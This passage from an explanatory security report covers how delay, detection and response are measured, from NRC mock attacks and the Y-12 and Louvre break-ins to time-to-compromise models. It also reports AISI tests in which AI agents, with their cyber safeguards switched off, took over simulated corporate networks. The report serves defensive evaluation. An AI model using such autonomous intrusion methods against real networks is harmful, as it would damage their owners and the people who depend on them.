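With a third thief, the cabinet's sensor triggers too late, and the test cannot rule this out because at most two people took part. The cage's sensor triggers early enough in all three rows, although without the cabinet it was 20 seconds too late. If only the original four sensors are counted, the probability of interruption rises from 0.975 to 0.9975. This improvement holds only while the thieves have to open the cabinet, and they may not have to, because its data cable leads to a network that the rating does not cover.

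A company with larger equipment could have the whole room rated instead. The DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* lists the same three entry times for Class 5 vault doors as for the cabinets. The walls need their own rating, and EN 1143-1 requires at least one attack on the wall and one on the door to grade a complete strongroom.

If a data centre publishes a delay figure for a cage or server room, a customer needs to know what tools the testers used, how many people attacked, how they counted the time and how large an opening counted as a breach. The customer should also ask whether the testers attacked the finished room or a sample panel, because a cage with a well-tested door can still have a weak joint where the mesh meets the floor, and a thief would attack there instead.

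## Exercises and real break-ins

Barrier tests measure only delay. A site can stage an attack to learn whether guards notice it and arrive in time, or analysts can reconstruct a real one.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

In a force-on-force exercise, mock attackers try to reach a target on a working site while guards try to stop them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs these exercises every three years at each nuclear power plant and at the two fuel plants that handle highly enriched uranium. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the latest results, for 2025.

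Inspectors first tour the site, note the number and positions of the defenders, and play out attacks on a model of the plant. With help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they then write attack scenarios that target the weaknesses they found. A mock attack team carries these out, normally in two exercises per inspection. The plant uses two guard forces, one to take part and one to keep protecting the reactor. Electronic equipment simulates the gunfire and explosives.

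At a power plant, the attackers try to reach a "target set" and pretend to destroy it. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the pool that cools spent fuel. Inspectors grade each exercise on a four-part scale.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The plant carried out its approved protection plan effectively | 30 |
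| Marginal | The guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers reached some of it first | 1 |
| Ineffective | The plant did not carry out its plan effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much for a verdict | 0 |
| Cancelled | Bad weather (two) and a lapse in government funding (one) | 3 |

An exercise's grade depends on the plan as well as on who wins. If guards defeat the attackers with tactics that the plan did not foresee, inspectors may call the result indeterminate. Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. Inspectors rated all the resulting findings green, the lowest level of significance.

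The 30 effective exercises out of 33 do not mean that a typical plant has a 91 percent chance of defeating an attack, because inspectors pick scenarios to hit weak points and the total pools 18 sites. Each site has only two exercises every three years. Two effective exercises are as weak evidence as two successful cabinet tests. At 95 percent confidence, the site's true success rate could still be as low as 37 percent. After 2028, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise that the plant runs itself. After one success, the true rate could be as low as 22 percent.

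The public figures also contain no times. An effective rating means that the guards arrived soon enough and won, whether they had 3 seconds or 3 minutes to spare. The NRC sends the details to Congress in a non-public document. It inspects cybersecurity under a separate procedure, which produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. Neither inspection necessarily covers an attack that combines hacking with a break-in.

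### How an exercise differs from an attack

Guards in an exercise know that an attack is coming. Inspectors have already toured the site, and the second guard force is there only to take part. Expecting an attack may speed up the guards' response. In the example of the thieves and the drives, a response 25 seconds faster would raise the probability of interruption from 0.975 to 0.9975.

Guards may also learn what a test contains. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, two guards saw computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance, according to the *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General. The office had reported this in 2004, along with accounts of improper conduct in tests going back to the mid-1980s. According to a later review by the office, an inspector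 found a test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. Officials suspended the testing and rewrote the test.

Safety rules limit what an exercise can measure. Mock attackers cannot blow open a real door, so the organisers decide how long they must wait before going through it. That figure comes from barrier tests or judgement, and the exercise does not test it. The guards do run to their positions, so an exercise provides better evidence about response than about delay.

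The starting point also affects an exercise's results. If the attackers start inside the fence, the exercise leaves out the fence's delay and sensors, so the site looks weaker than it is. If they start outside while the guards are watching for them, detection looks better than it would on an ordinary night.

The NRC calls its exercises the most realistic evaluation short of an actual attack. The military advisers help make the attacks demanding, and the indeterminate grade lets inspectors set aside an exercise that went wrong, but neither measure removes the effect of advance notice. The NRC says the exercises are meant to find serious deficiencies in a plant's plan so that the plant can correct them. Advance notice does little harm to that purpose, because a plan that fails when the guards are ready will probably also fail when they are not, but it makes a pass much weaker evidence than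 a failure.

Simulated attacks can be repeated far more often than live exercises. A Sandia team simulated 9,600 attacks on a small reactor, while the NRC staged 33 exercises in 2025. Simulation can also compare designs before anyone pays for them. In their model of the plant with the basement vault, Cipiti and colleagues set ten guards, and two police officers who would arrive after 10 minutes, against four to eight attackers. The guards prevented theft by up to six outsiders at least 75 percent of the time. Sabotage succeeded much more often, as did theft with inside help.

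The team then tried several changes. Installing interlocking doors that trap an intruder and moving outdoor patrols indoors were cheap and made a large difference. A more extensive package added sensors beyond the site boundary, rocks that slow people on foot, and protected firing positions. With it, the guards succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in every scenario.

A simulation includes only the human failings that its programmers thought of. For example, simulated guards don't get tired of false alarms unless someone programs them to.

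### Y-12: the alarms that guards dismissed

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences at the Y-12 plant and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They defaced it and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. The plant planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The inspector general published the order of events without clock times, but *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the US watchdog group POGO, reports that the protesters stayed at the building, singing and chanting, for about 20 minutes until a single guard arrived.

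| Chance to detect or stop the protesters | What happened |
|---|---|
| Alarms at the fences | Several went off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look |
| Movable camera | It showed the protesters cutting a fence, but the officer operating it did not notice them |
| Local alarm in the building | An officer silenced it without looking outside |
| Fixed camera covering the area | It had been out of order for about six months |
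| Noise of the hammer | Officers assumed that maintenance workers were making it |
| First officer to arrive | He took a phone call in his vehicle and noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender |

Detection failed even though the sensors reacted. Detection includes checking the alarm, so it was not complete until the protesters gave themselves up. The response was also poor. The first officer did not secure the area or draw a weapon, and the protesters kept taking things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

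Several good sensors can fail to protect a site if operators check alarms poorly. Three fences, each with the 0.85 probability of detection from the earlier example, would all miss an intruder fewer than four times in 1,000. That figure assumes that operators recognise 90 percent of real alarms. If they have grown used to false alarms and recognise only 10 percent (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of the three fences leads to detection falls to 26 percent. If an operator who dismisses the first alarm also dismisses the next two, the chance is about 10 percent, and the second and third fences add almost nothing.

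The inspector general found several reasons why officers might stop believing alarms. False alarms were a known problem, and a senior official thought they had contributed to complacency. When equipment broke, the plant sent an officer to look instead of repairing it quickly. Officers coming on duty did not know which devices were out of order. Y-12 also gave camera repairs a lower priority than Pantex did, a weapons plant in Texas where managers classed cameras as critical.

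A path calculation made beforehand could still have missed the problem. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, another office of the department concluded that the systems at Y-12 gave a high probability of detecting intruders, but its review covered only the alarm system. An analyst who used that result as the probability of detection at each fence would have given the plant a very good score.

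A calculation that included how officers checked alarms would have revealed the weakness, but only if the figures were realistic. Managers had some of the data, since they received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults. There was no figure for the chance that an officer who heard an alarm would go and look properly. When staff tested a device, they checked only that it was sending a signal.

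The protesters stayed outside the building, so the break-in did not test the walls and doors that still stood between them and the uranium. During construction, the project had dropped plans for an additional barrier outside. One official defended that decision by citing the building's strength, while others attributed it to the budget.

### The Louvre: a margin of 30 seconds

On the morning of Sunday 19 October 2025, thieves parked a truck with a lift beside the Louvre in Paris while the museum was open. Two of them rode up to a balcony, cut through a window and stole jewels worth €88 million by one estimate.

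Two official accounts give times, both in sworn testimony to the Assemblée nationale. The testimony of the inspectors who led the culture ministry's inquiry is in *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), and the Paris police prefect's is in *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026).

| Time | Event | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | The truck parks on the pavement | Prefect |
| 9:34 | The window alarm goes off | Inspectors |
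| 9:35:33 | The museum's control room phones the local police station | Inspectors |
| 9:36 or 9:37 | The museum triggers its direct alarm to the police | Inspectors (9:36), prefect (9:37) |
| 9:37 | Police send the four nearest crews | Prefect |
| 9:38 | The control room brings up the outdoor camera | Inspectors |
| 9:39 | The first police car arrives | Prefect |

Noël Corbin, the head of the inspectorate, said that with 30 more seconds, the museum's private guards or the police could have prevented the escape. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported the same figure from a hearing in the French Senate.

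Only one of the two cameras near the break-in was working. It was an old analogue model with a poor picture, but it filmed the preparations clearly, including the lift going up. The control room had too few screens to show every camera, so nobody looked at this footage until 9:38.

Here delay failed first. The window alarm reacted within 2 seconds, but the glass held for only about 3 seconds and the display cases for about 2 minutes. Assuming the thieves needed another minute to cross the gallery, climb out and ride down, they had roughly 3 minutes of work left when the alarm sounded. The police took at least 3 minutes and 27 seconds to arrive after the phone call. On these figures, they would have been late even if the control room had called them immediately. The critical detection point was therefore outside the building, where the only working sensor was a camera that nobody was watching.

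Poor information also slowed the response. Staff in the control room could see two men with power cutters in the gallery, but a lowered blind hid the window they had used. The private guards outside waited more than two minutes to learn that the thieves had come from the riverside. According to the inspectors, the police first headed for the glass pyramid, the main entrance, and passed the thieves, who were leaving. The prefect doubts that this delayed the police by minutes and says that some officers searched outside while others went in to find out what had happened.

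The witnesses also disagree about when the attack began. Corbin put the window alarm at 9:34, which means the control room took at least 34 seconds to phone the police, longer than the thieves' 30-second margin. His colleague Bertrand Munin said that the control room called only seconds after the break-in began. A quicker call could have made up the 30 seconds only if Corbin is right. Times rounded to the minute are too imprecise for analysing such a small margin. To learn from its own incidents, a data centre would need its door sensors, network logs and guards' radios to run on the same clock.

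A path calculation would have shown the weakness, and a 2018 security audit of the gallery by the jeweller Van Cleef & Arpels came close to one. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *La protection du patrimoine national et la sécurisation des musées* (Portier and Corbière, 2026), calls it a cruel irony that the audit described the method the thieves later used. The auditors recommended infrared beams along the balcony and a dedicated camera, which would have moved detection outwards. They also wanted the window glass to be as strong as that of the display cases.

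The museum installed stronger display cases but did not strengthen the windows to match, partly because different departments managed the cases and the building. It had removed a grille from the window in 2003 and decided not to put it back, supposedly because firefighters needed the access. The firefighters told the inspectors that nobody had asked them. Guy Amsellem, one of the inspectors, thinks stronger window glass would have provided the missing seconds. The thieves needed more than 30 seconds to cut an arm-sized hole in a display case, so windows as strong as the cases would probably have delayed them by more than their margin of escape.

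The auditors' figures would still have been out of date by 2025, because the auditors had tested glass against guns and sledgehammers, and the thieves brought battery-powered cutters. Munin said jewellers on the nearby Place Vendôme replace their display cases every five years to keep up with such tools.

The museum's managers did not treat the audit as urgent. Their risk register scored theft by intruders at 8 out of 64, down from 12 a year earlier, and marked it green. According to the inquiry summary in the Ministère de la Culture's *Enquête administrative confiée à l'IGAC à la suite du vol*, this risk had been underestimated for more than 20 years. Portier and Corbière found that a plan to modernise the security equipment was over two years late, and that managers had refused requests to replace obsolete devices because the plan was coming. Warnings continued until shortly before the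 theft. According to Grégoire's *Situation du musée du Louvre à Paris*, a deputy's written question to the government that cites *Le Monde*, police sent the museum a security report on 29 August 2025.

### What exercises and break-ins can each show

Exercises produce data on defenders' successes as well as their failures. The Y-12 and Louvre cases are known because the defenders failed, so they cannot show how often the same guards would have stopped other intruders. The organisers of an exercise can also choose the attacker, time each step, and repeat the attack after changing one thing. If the Louvre had run the robbery twice as an exercise, once with the guards told which window to go to and once without, it would know how many seconds that information saved.

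Real break-ins show how a site works on an ordinary day. If an exercise had been scheduled at Y-12, managers would have had every reason to repair the camera, and guards to look out of the window. A real intruder may also choose an attack that nobody has practised. At the Louvre, only 3 percent of the staff in the department responsible for surveillance had training for theft and intrusion. Most preparation had been for terrorist attacks, and staff followed it by leading visitors to safety. A week later, the museum's head of surveillance wrote that nobody had considered the scenario, although the audit had described it.

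Small unannounced tests can combine some advantages of exercises and real break-ins. A tester could trip one door sensor in a data centre on a random night and time how long somebody takes to look at the right door and raise the alarm. The test would involve the usual staff and the equipment in its current condition, including any faults. The Sandia course *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* lists such limited tests alongside full exercises. They ruin no equipment, so a company could run enough of them to get the 28 successes in a row that are impractical for most tests of safes.

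The guards would have to know that such tests take place, and the tester would need a way to call one off before anyone got hurt. A second tester could test the network by starting an unusual transfer of harmless data. These tests would measure the time to detection and to the start of the response. They would not measure delay, though in both break-ins the attackers got past the outer barriers faster than the defenders had allowed for.

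## How long software holds out in tests

Testers measure how long a steel barrier lasts by cutting through it, but they can't test software that way, and Schwartau concluded that nobody could measure the protection time of a network. Researchers have tried to measure it since the 1990s, first by timing people who broke into computers and then by estimating times from lists of known flaws. In 2026 they also began timing AI agents, which are AI models that can work through an attack on their own.

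### Timing human attackers

In the 1990s, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden invited undergraduates to attack a group of linked computers and recorded their activity continuously (*Security intrusion process*, 1997). *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses the data to divide an attack into three phases. In the first, attackers are still learning and rarely succeed. In the second, they use standard methods and succeed much more often. In the third, they have run out of standard methods and have to invent new ones, so successes become rare again.

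During the standard phase, the times between break-ins followed an exponential distribution, like the attack times in Bud Ecosystem's model of a race between harm and mitigation. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the methods engineers use to predict machine breakdowns might also work for security.

*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) reports that a team of two students needed about 4 hours per break-in on average. If break-in times followed an exponential distribution with that average, 22 percent would be under an hour and 5 percent over 12 hours. McQueen's team could not tell whether the 4 hours were the students' combined working time or each student's, in which case the total would be 8 hours. Man-minutes on a safe have the same ambiguity. The figure is also the average time between break-ins anywhere in the system, and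 a thief on a particular path may need much longer to get past a particular barrier.

*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) used far more data, covering the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution, with many short times and a few very long ones, fitted the time between intrusions better than an exponential distribution did. A Pareto distribution, which also has a long tail, was a better fit than the exponential for the time to the first intrusion. Intrusions also tended to come faster on computers that had already had several.

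The choice of distribution matters most for the quickest attacks. If the average gap between intrusions is 100 days, 5 percent of the gaps are shorter than 5 days with an exponential distribution. With a log-normal distribution that has the same average and a wide spread (a standard deviation of 1.5 for the logarithm), 11 percent are that short. Holm's gaps do not measure delay in Sandia's sense, because they include weeks in which nobody was attacking the computer.

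### Estimating delay from known flaws

McQueen and colleagues at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed a formula that estimates how long an attacker needs to take over one computer, given the attacker's skill and the number of known flaws on the machine. They wanted an estimate for a small industrial control system that nobody had timed an attack on.

An attacker who already has an exploit, a working method of using a flaw, needs 1 working day on average, and the times follow a beta distribution with a maximum of 5 days. If the computer has known flaws but the attacker has no exploit ready, each attempt to find or write one takes 5.8 days on average. These times follow a gamma distribution, which has no maximum. If none of the flaws is usable, the attacker has to find a new one or wait for somebody else to publish it. New flaws appear about every 30 days, and the waiting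 times follow an exponential distribution.

The chance that the attacker has a suitable exploit ready is

P = 1 − e^(−vm/k),

where v is the number of known flaws on the computer, m is the number of exploits the attacker has, and k is the 9,447 flaws in a public database at the time. McQueen's team gave a novice 50 exploits and an expert 450. For an expert facing 19 flaws, P is about 0.60. The team assumed that an expert can write an exploit for any known flaw at the first attempt, so the average time is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days.

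| Attacker's skill | 19 known flaws | 11 known flaws | No known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Expert | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

The first two columns of times are for the weakest computer in the control system, before and after a security upgrade. The upgrade removed 86 percent of the serious holes that a scanner had found across the whole system, but it added less than a day to the time an expert would need, because an expert would go through the weakest computer. By the formula, an expert would need 5.6 days to break into a computer with a single known flaw. Fixing 18 of the 19 flaws therefore adds less than 3 days, and fixing the last one adds another 15.

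McQueen and colleagues also considered an "open door" model, in which a determined attacker can get in as easily through one known flaw as through 20. They rejected it as too pessimistic for attackers in general but saw some merit in it for highly skilled attackers set on one site. Someone who wants a particular company's model weights is likely to be that kind of attacker.

They did not validate the times in the table, and some of the inputs are rough. They chose the average of 1 day "somewhat arbitrarily", and one expert judged which of 20 sample flaws a novice or a beginner could use. The formula also mixes working days with calendar days, because the 1 day is 8 hours of work and the 5.8 days run from the announcement of a flaw to the release of an exploit. The 21 days assume that the attacker starts without a secret flaw (a zero-day). An attacker who already has one would need far less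 time. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* proposes a replacement that uses the beta distribution, because of mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original.

An attack on a cluster takes several steps, and an analyst has to combine their times. *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) draws the stages of an attack as points in a graph and puts the expected time on each link between them. The quickest attack is the path with the smallest total. Later tools replace the single total with a distribution. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* uses Markov chains, models that move between states with fixed probabilities, and presents the result as a way to compare systems. *A Model-Based Time-to-Compromise Estimator to Assess the Security Posture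 of Vulnerable Networks* (Alshawish, Spielvogel and de Meer, 2019) uses Monte Carlo simulation.

Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, treat every step as exponential, including the defender's detection and mitigation. If an attacker has a chance p of completing a step within time t, the rate of success is

λ = −ln(1 − p) / t.

For example, assuming a constant success rate, a 10 percent chance of success within 10 hours implies a rate of 0.0105 per hour and an average time to success of 95 hours. Under this assumption, an attacker with unlimited time always succeeds.

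Adding up steps changes the shape of the distribution of attack times as well as the average. If an attack consists of a single exponentially distributed step averaging 20 hours, the attacker has a 33 percent chance of finishing within 8 hours. With five independent exponential steps averaging 4 hours each, the average total is still 20 hours, but the chance of finishing within 8 hours falls to 5 percent. If the defender needs 8 hours to respond, an analyst who knows only the average could therefore be wrong by a factor of six about the attacker's chance of finishing first.

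### AI agents on practice networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent can attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14 hours.

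AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

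Both ranges were easy targets because the agent started with network access, faced no defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy has stronger controls, and AISI did not plant a way in, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but two later models solved it in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

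If run times were exponential with a median of 15.4 hours, the fastest of 12 runs would average less than 2 hours, and there would be only about a 6 percent chance that all 12 took longer than 5 hours and 18 minutes. The actual runs look more like a series of required steps, although 12 are too few to be sure.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so a user of the public version would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The times would probably be longer on a correctly configured network.

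Test times are useful for a timeline even without defenders. Agents that lose nothing by setting off alerts are in the same position as Sandia's attacker after the critical detection point, who ignores the alarms and hurries. Their times are therefore closest to the delay that remains after detection, which is the delay that counts. However, real defenders would be disconnecting computers and cancelling passwords during those hours, which might slow or stop the agent.

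### What happens to last year's delay figure

Suppose a company hired human experts to attack its network, and they needed 20 working hours. If they started at 9 a.m. on a Monday and worked 8 hours a day, they would finish at 1 p.m. on Wednesday, 52 hours later. An agent working at the same speed would finish at 5 a.m. on Tuesday because it would work through the night. If GPT-6 Astra started Zero Energy at 5 p.m. on Friday, the beginning of Schwartau's 64-hour weekend, its median run would end around noon on Sunday. GPT-6.2 Astra's would end on Saturday morning.

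AI agents also increase the number of people who can carry out an attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hard capture-the-flag exercises, in which contestants break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Both novices and technically trained people found them very difficult, even with eight hours and the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents. In the table of estimated times above, raising a novice to expert level cuts the delay at a computer with 19 known flaws from 55.5 days to 2.9. If AI also cut the time for writing an exploit from 5.8 days to 1, the expert's delay would be 1 day for any number of known flaws. The open-door model that McQueen and colleagues found too pessimistic would then be almost exact.

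AISI tracks this change by the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In its standard test setup, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year, from 16 minutes to about an hour and a half. Two models released after that estimate were well above the trend.

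These figures have weaknesses. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Task length also measures which jobs a model can finish, and the model may take much more or less time than a person would. A defender therefore cannot convert the trend into a delay time, but can use it to decide how soon to repeat a test.

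The gap between the best commercial models and those that anyone can download, whose safeguards a user can remove, also helps in estimating how long software will hold out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this gap at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, software defences that today's best commercial model can defeat may hold out for only a few more months against an ordinary criminal, and a capable state may be able to defeat them already.

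At $168 a run, 28 runs of the test would cost about $4,700 and would not damage the network. The low price also helps attackers. RAND's weakest attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could pay for five runs at the median cost.

### Whether software can have a time rating

In *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics*, Bellovin (2006) argues that ratings like those for safes are impossible for current software, although he wanted such ratings. Any program, including security software, can contain a mistake, and a single mistake can remove all the protection at once. An attacker can buy a copy of the same product and look for the mistake in private, so the search gives the defender no time to detect the attack.

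Adding layers helps less than it appears to, because the attacker can defeat them one at a time. A lock with three dials of 100 numbers each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, a thief needs at most 300 tries. An attacker also knows when each software layer has given way, so the total effort is the sum of the efforts for each layer. Bellovin wants systems in which the efforts multiply, but says that nobody knows how to build them. Layers that detected a break and repaired themselves might achieve this, as long as the repair finished before the next layer fell. Lohn's delay strategy also requires repairs to finish in that time.

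The Zero Energy network is an example of brittleness. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, but the finished network still had a setup error that helped an attacker.

Effort may still be worth measuring, because a rating can describe many attempts without predicting any single one. Engineers can state how long light bulbs last on average without knowing when a particular bulb will fail. Jonsson and Olovsson's exponential distribution even fits Bellovin's description of software, because an exponential barrier does not weaken under attack before it fails completely. The resulting rating would be low, however. If the average break-in takes 4 hours, 5 percent of break-ins take less than 12 minutes, so a defender who wanted 95 percent confidence could count on only 12 minutes of delay.

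AI agents make the statistical approach more practical because a tester can run the same attacker many times under the same conditions, whereas a student remembers the last attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate on that network is at least 78 percent.

Tests can only show how weak a network is. A run that succeeds in 5 hours and 18 minutes proves that the network can fall that quickly, but failed runs do not prove that it will hold, because a better attacker may succeed. A tester who had only GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded no successes against Zero Energy and might have concluded that it was very strong, but the successor models solved it every time. Steel barriers have the same problem when a new tool appears, but new tools for steel are rarer, and a thief has to carry them to the site.

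Test results also go out of date because the owner will close any way in that an agent finds, and the measured time then no longer describes the network. By contrast, testers who saw through a safe learn something about other safes of the same model. If many companies use the same software, one published flaw weakens all of them at once, so their barriers do not fail independently.

Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans, in *Measuring Security*, point out that any security metric requires assumptions and abstractions. Anyone giving a delay figure would have to state the attacker, starting access, software version and date it assumes. Experts' estimates need similar care. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, broke nine kinds of attack into steps. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change one kind, and language models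 simulating experts did the same for the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree.

Time tests are most reliable for comparing two versions of the same network. If the same agent needs a median of 15 hours to break in before a change and 40 hours after it, the change probably helped against that agent. When a test is used to certify a cluster, a fast break-in is strong evidence against the claimed delay, but a slow one is only weak evidence for it.

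### Timing detection and response

Defenders can time their own detection and response more easily. In a joint exercise, often called a purple-team exercise, one group carries out an attack technique while the other watches the alarms, and they compare what they recorded after each step. Suppose the attackers copy a password file at 10:00. The alert appears 40 seconds later, and an analyst opens it at 10:06 and cuts the computer off from the network at 10:15. Detection took 40 seconds and response took 14 minutes and 20 seconds, including more than 5 minutes before anyone opened the alert.

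The testers know exactly when the attack began, which victims of real break-ins often do not, and the defenders' equipment records what happens next. The testers don't have to find a new flaw, because they can give themselves the access they need. They can also repeat the step on another night with different staff. Between exercises, a company can track other measures of its defences automatically. Lippmann and Riordan, in *Threat-Based Risk Assessment for Enterprise Networks*, designed risk measures that a computer can calculate continuously from network data.

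The tested system should match the real one as closely as possible. When AISI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, it ran the agents in a test environment with the same detection systems and defences as the live one. Every model it tried found problems worth fixing.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs a more standardised test. It maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real hackers have used. In its evaluations, testers imitate a known hacking group step by step against security products. MITRE then publishes which steps each product detected and how informative its alerts were, and some rounds have also marked late detections. Buyers can compare products on the same attack, but the results depend on which group MITRE chooses. They are also weak evidence of how well a particular company would respond, because its product may have different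 settings and its analysts may be tired.

Times from joint exercises and MITRE's evaluations apply only to the techniques the testers tried. Attackers can use others, and AI agents may make this more common. According to Constantin, AISI said the models on Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. A detector that recognises a well-known tool within seconds may not react to a new one that does the same job.

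Some developers now put an attacking AI and a defending AI on the same practice network, so that each has to react to the other. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* argues that static tests underestimate risk, and classifies the blocked and successful attacks by ATT&CK technique. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a live opponent can show testers techniques that nobody scripted.

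Cooperation also makes the measured times better than they would be against a stranger. If a technique produces no alert, the defenders adjust their sensors and repeat the test until it does. Suppose they test 50 techniques and detect 30 at the first attempt, then 48 after a week of adjustments. The network is now safer against those 50, but the first result, 60 percent, is a better guide than the final 96 percent to how it would do against a technique outside the list, because the defenders had not yet fitted their sensors to the test. A company that wants to use its exercises as evidence should record the first attempt at every technique, including the ones it missed.

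## Attacks that meet no delay

A timeline adds up the delays of the barriers on a path. The total is right only if the attacker has to spend time at every barrier, but one act can sometimes remove several barriers at once.

Suppose a company keeps its model weights behind five network layers. Each layer takes an attacker 8 hours to get through, and the company needs 24 hours to detect and stop an intrusion. The delays add up to 40 hours, 16 more than the defenders need. Now a thief steals an administrator's password that opens four of the layers. The thief needs only 8 hours for the fifth and finishes 16 hours before the defenders can stop the theft. Even if the company measured every layer correctly, four of the five delays apply only to an attacker who doesn't have that password.

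The thief is on a zero-delay path, a path where one or more barriers don't delay the attacker at all. A sixth layer that accepted the same password would raise the total on paper to 48 hours, but the thief would still need only 8. The average delay can also be misleading. If one attacker in ten has the password, the average is 36.8 hours, well above 24, but one attack in ten succeeds.

The password also makes detection slower. An intruder who forces a layer may cause failed logins, crashed programs or odd traffic, while a thief with the right password leaves the same records as the administrator. If the company practised until it could detect a forced entry in 2 hours and respond in 4, its total of 6 hours would be fast enough to stop even a thief who needs 8. But if the first four layers record only normal logins, and the staff don't notice the thief until the fifth layer, 5 hours after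 the theft begins, the total is 9 hours and the thief finishes an hour before the response does.

### Sensors that fail together

Path analysis multiplies the chances that each sensor misses the attacker, which assumes that the sensors fail independently. If each of the five layers has a 0.8 chance of detecting an intruder, the chance that all five miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about one in 3,000. Now let 2 percent of attackers have a password that makes them look authorised at every layer. The chance that no alarm sounds is then

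P(no alarm) = c + (1 − c) × (m₁ × m₂ × … × m₅),

where c is the chance that one shared cause silences all the sensors, and each m is the chance that a sensor misses for its own reasons. With c at 0.02, the result is 2.03 percent, about 63 times the first figure. A sixth sensor of the same kind would only lower it to 2.01 percent. Halving c would lower it to about 1 percent.

A shared account is one such cause. Others are a single server that collects all the alarms, a supplier that can update every product, and a flaw in software that several layers use. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's report on its work with about 50 partners to find flaws in widely used software, gives an example of a shared flaw. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that made it possible to forge certificates, the files that computers use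 to check whom they are talking to. Until the developers fixed it, five layers that all checked certificates with wolfSSL could have accepted the same forgery.

Ordinary sensor tests do not measure c. Testers who start with a stolen password can find out how many layers it opens and how many sensors it silences, but not how likely a real thief is to have one. Some attack models also leave out the shared cause. Kumar and colleagues use a malicious insider as the example for their timed attack tree, but they give each step its own random duration and leave "shared attack scenarios" to future work.

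### Flaws that only the attacker knows

An attacker can search for a zero-day, or secret flaw, before the defender's timeline begins, and one such flaw can open a brittle software layer completely. On the day of the attack, getting through that layer depends on whether the attacker still has a flaw that works.

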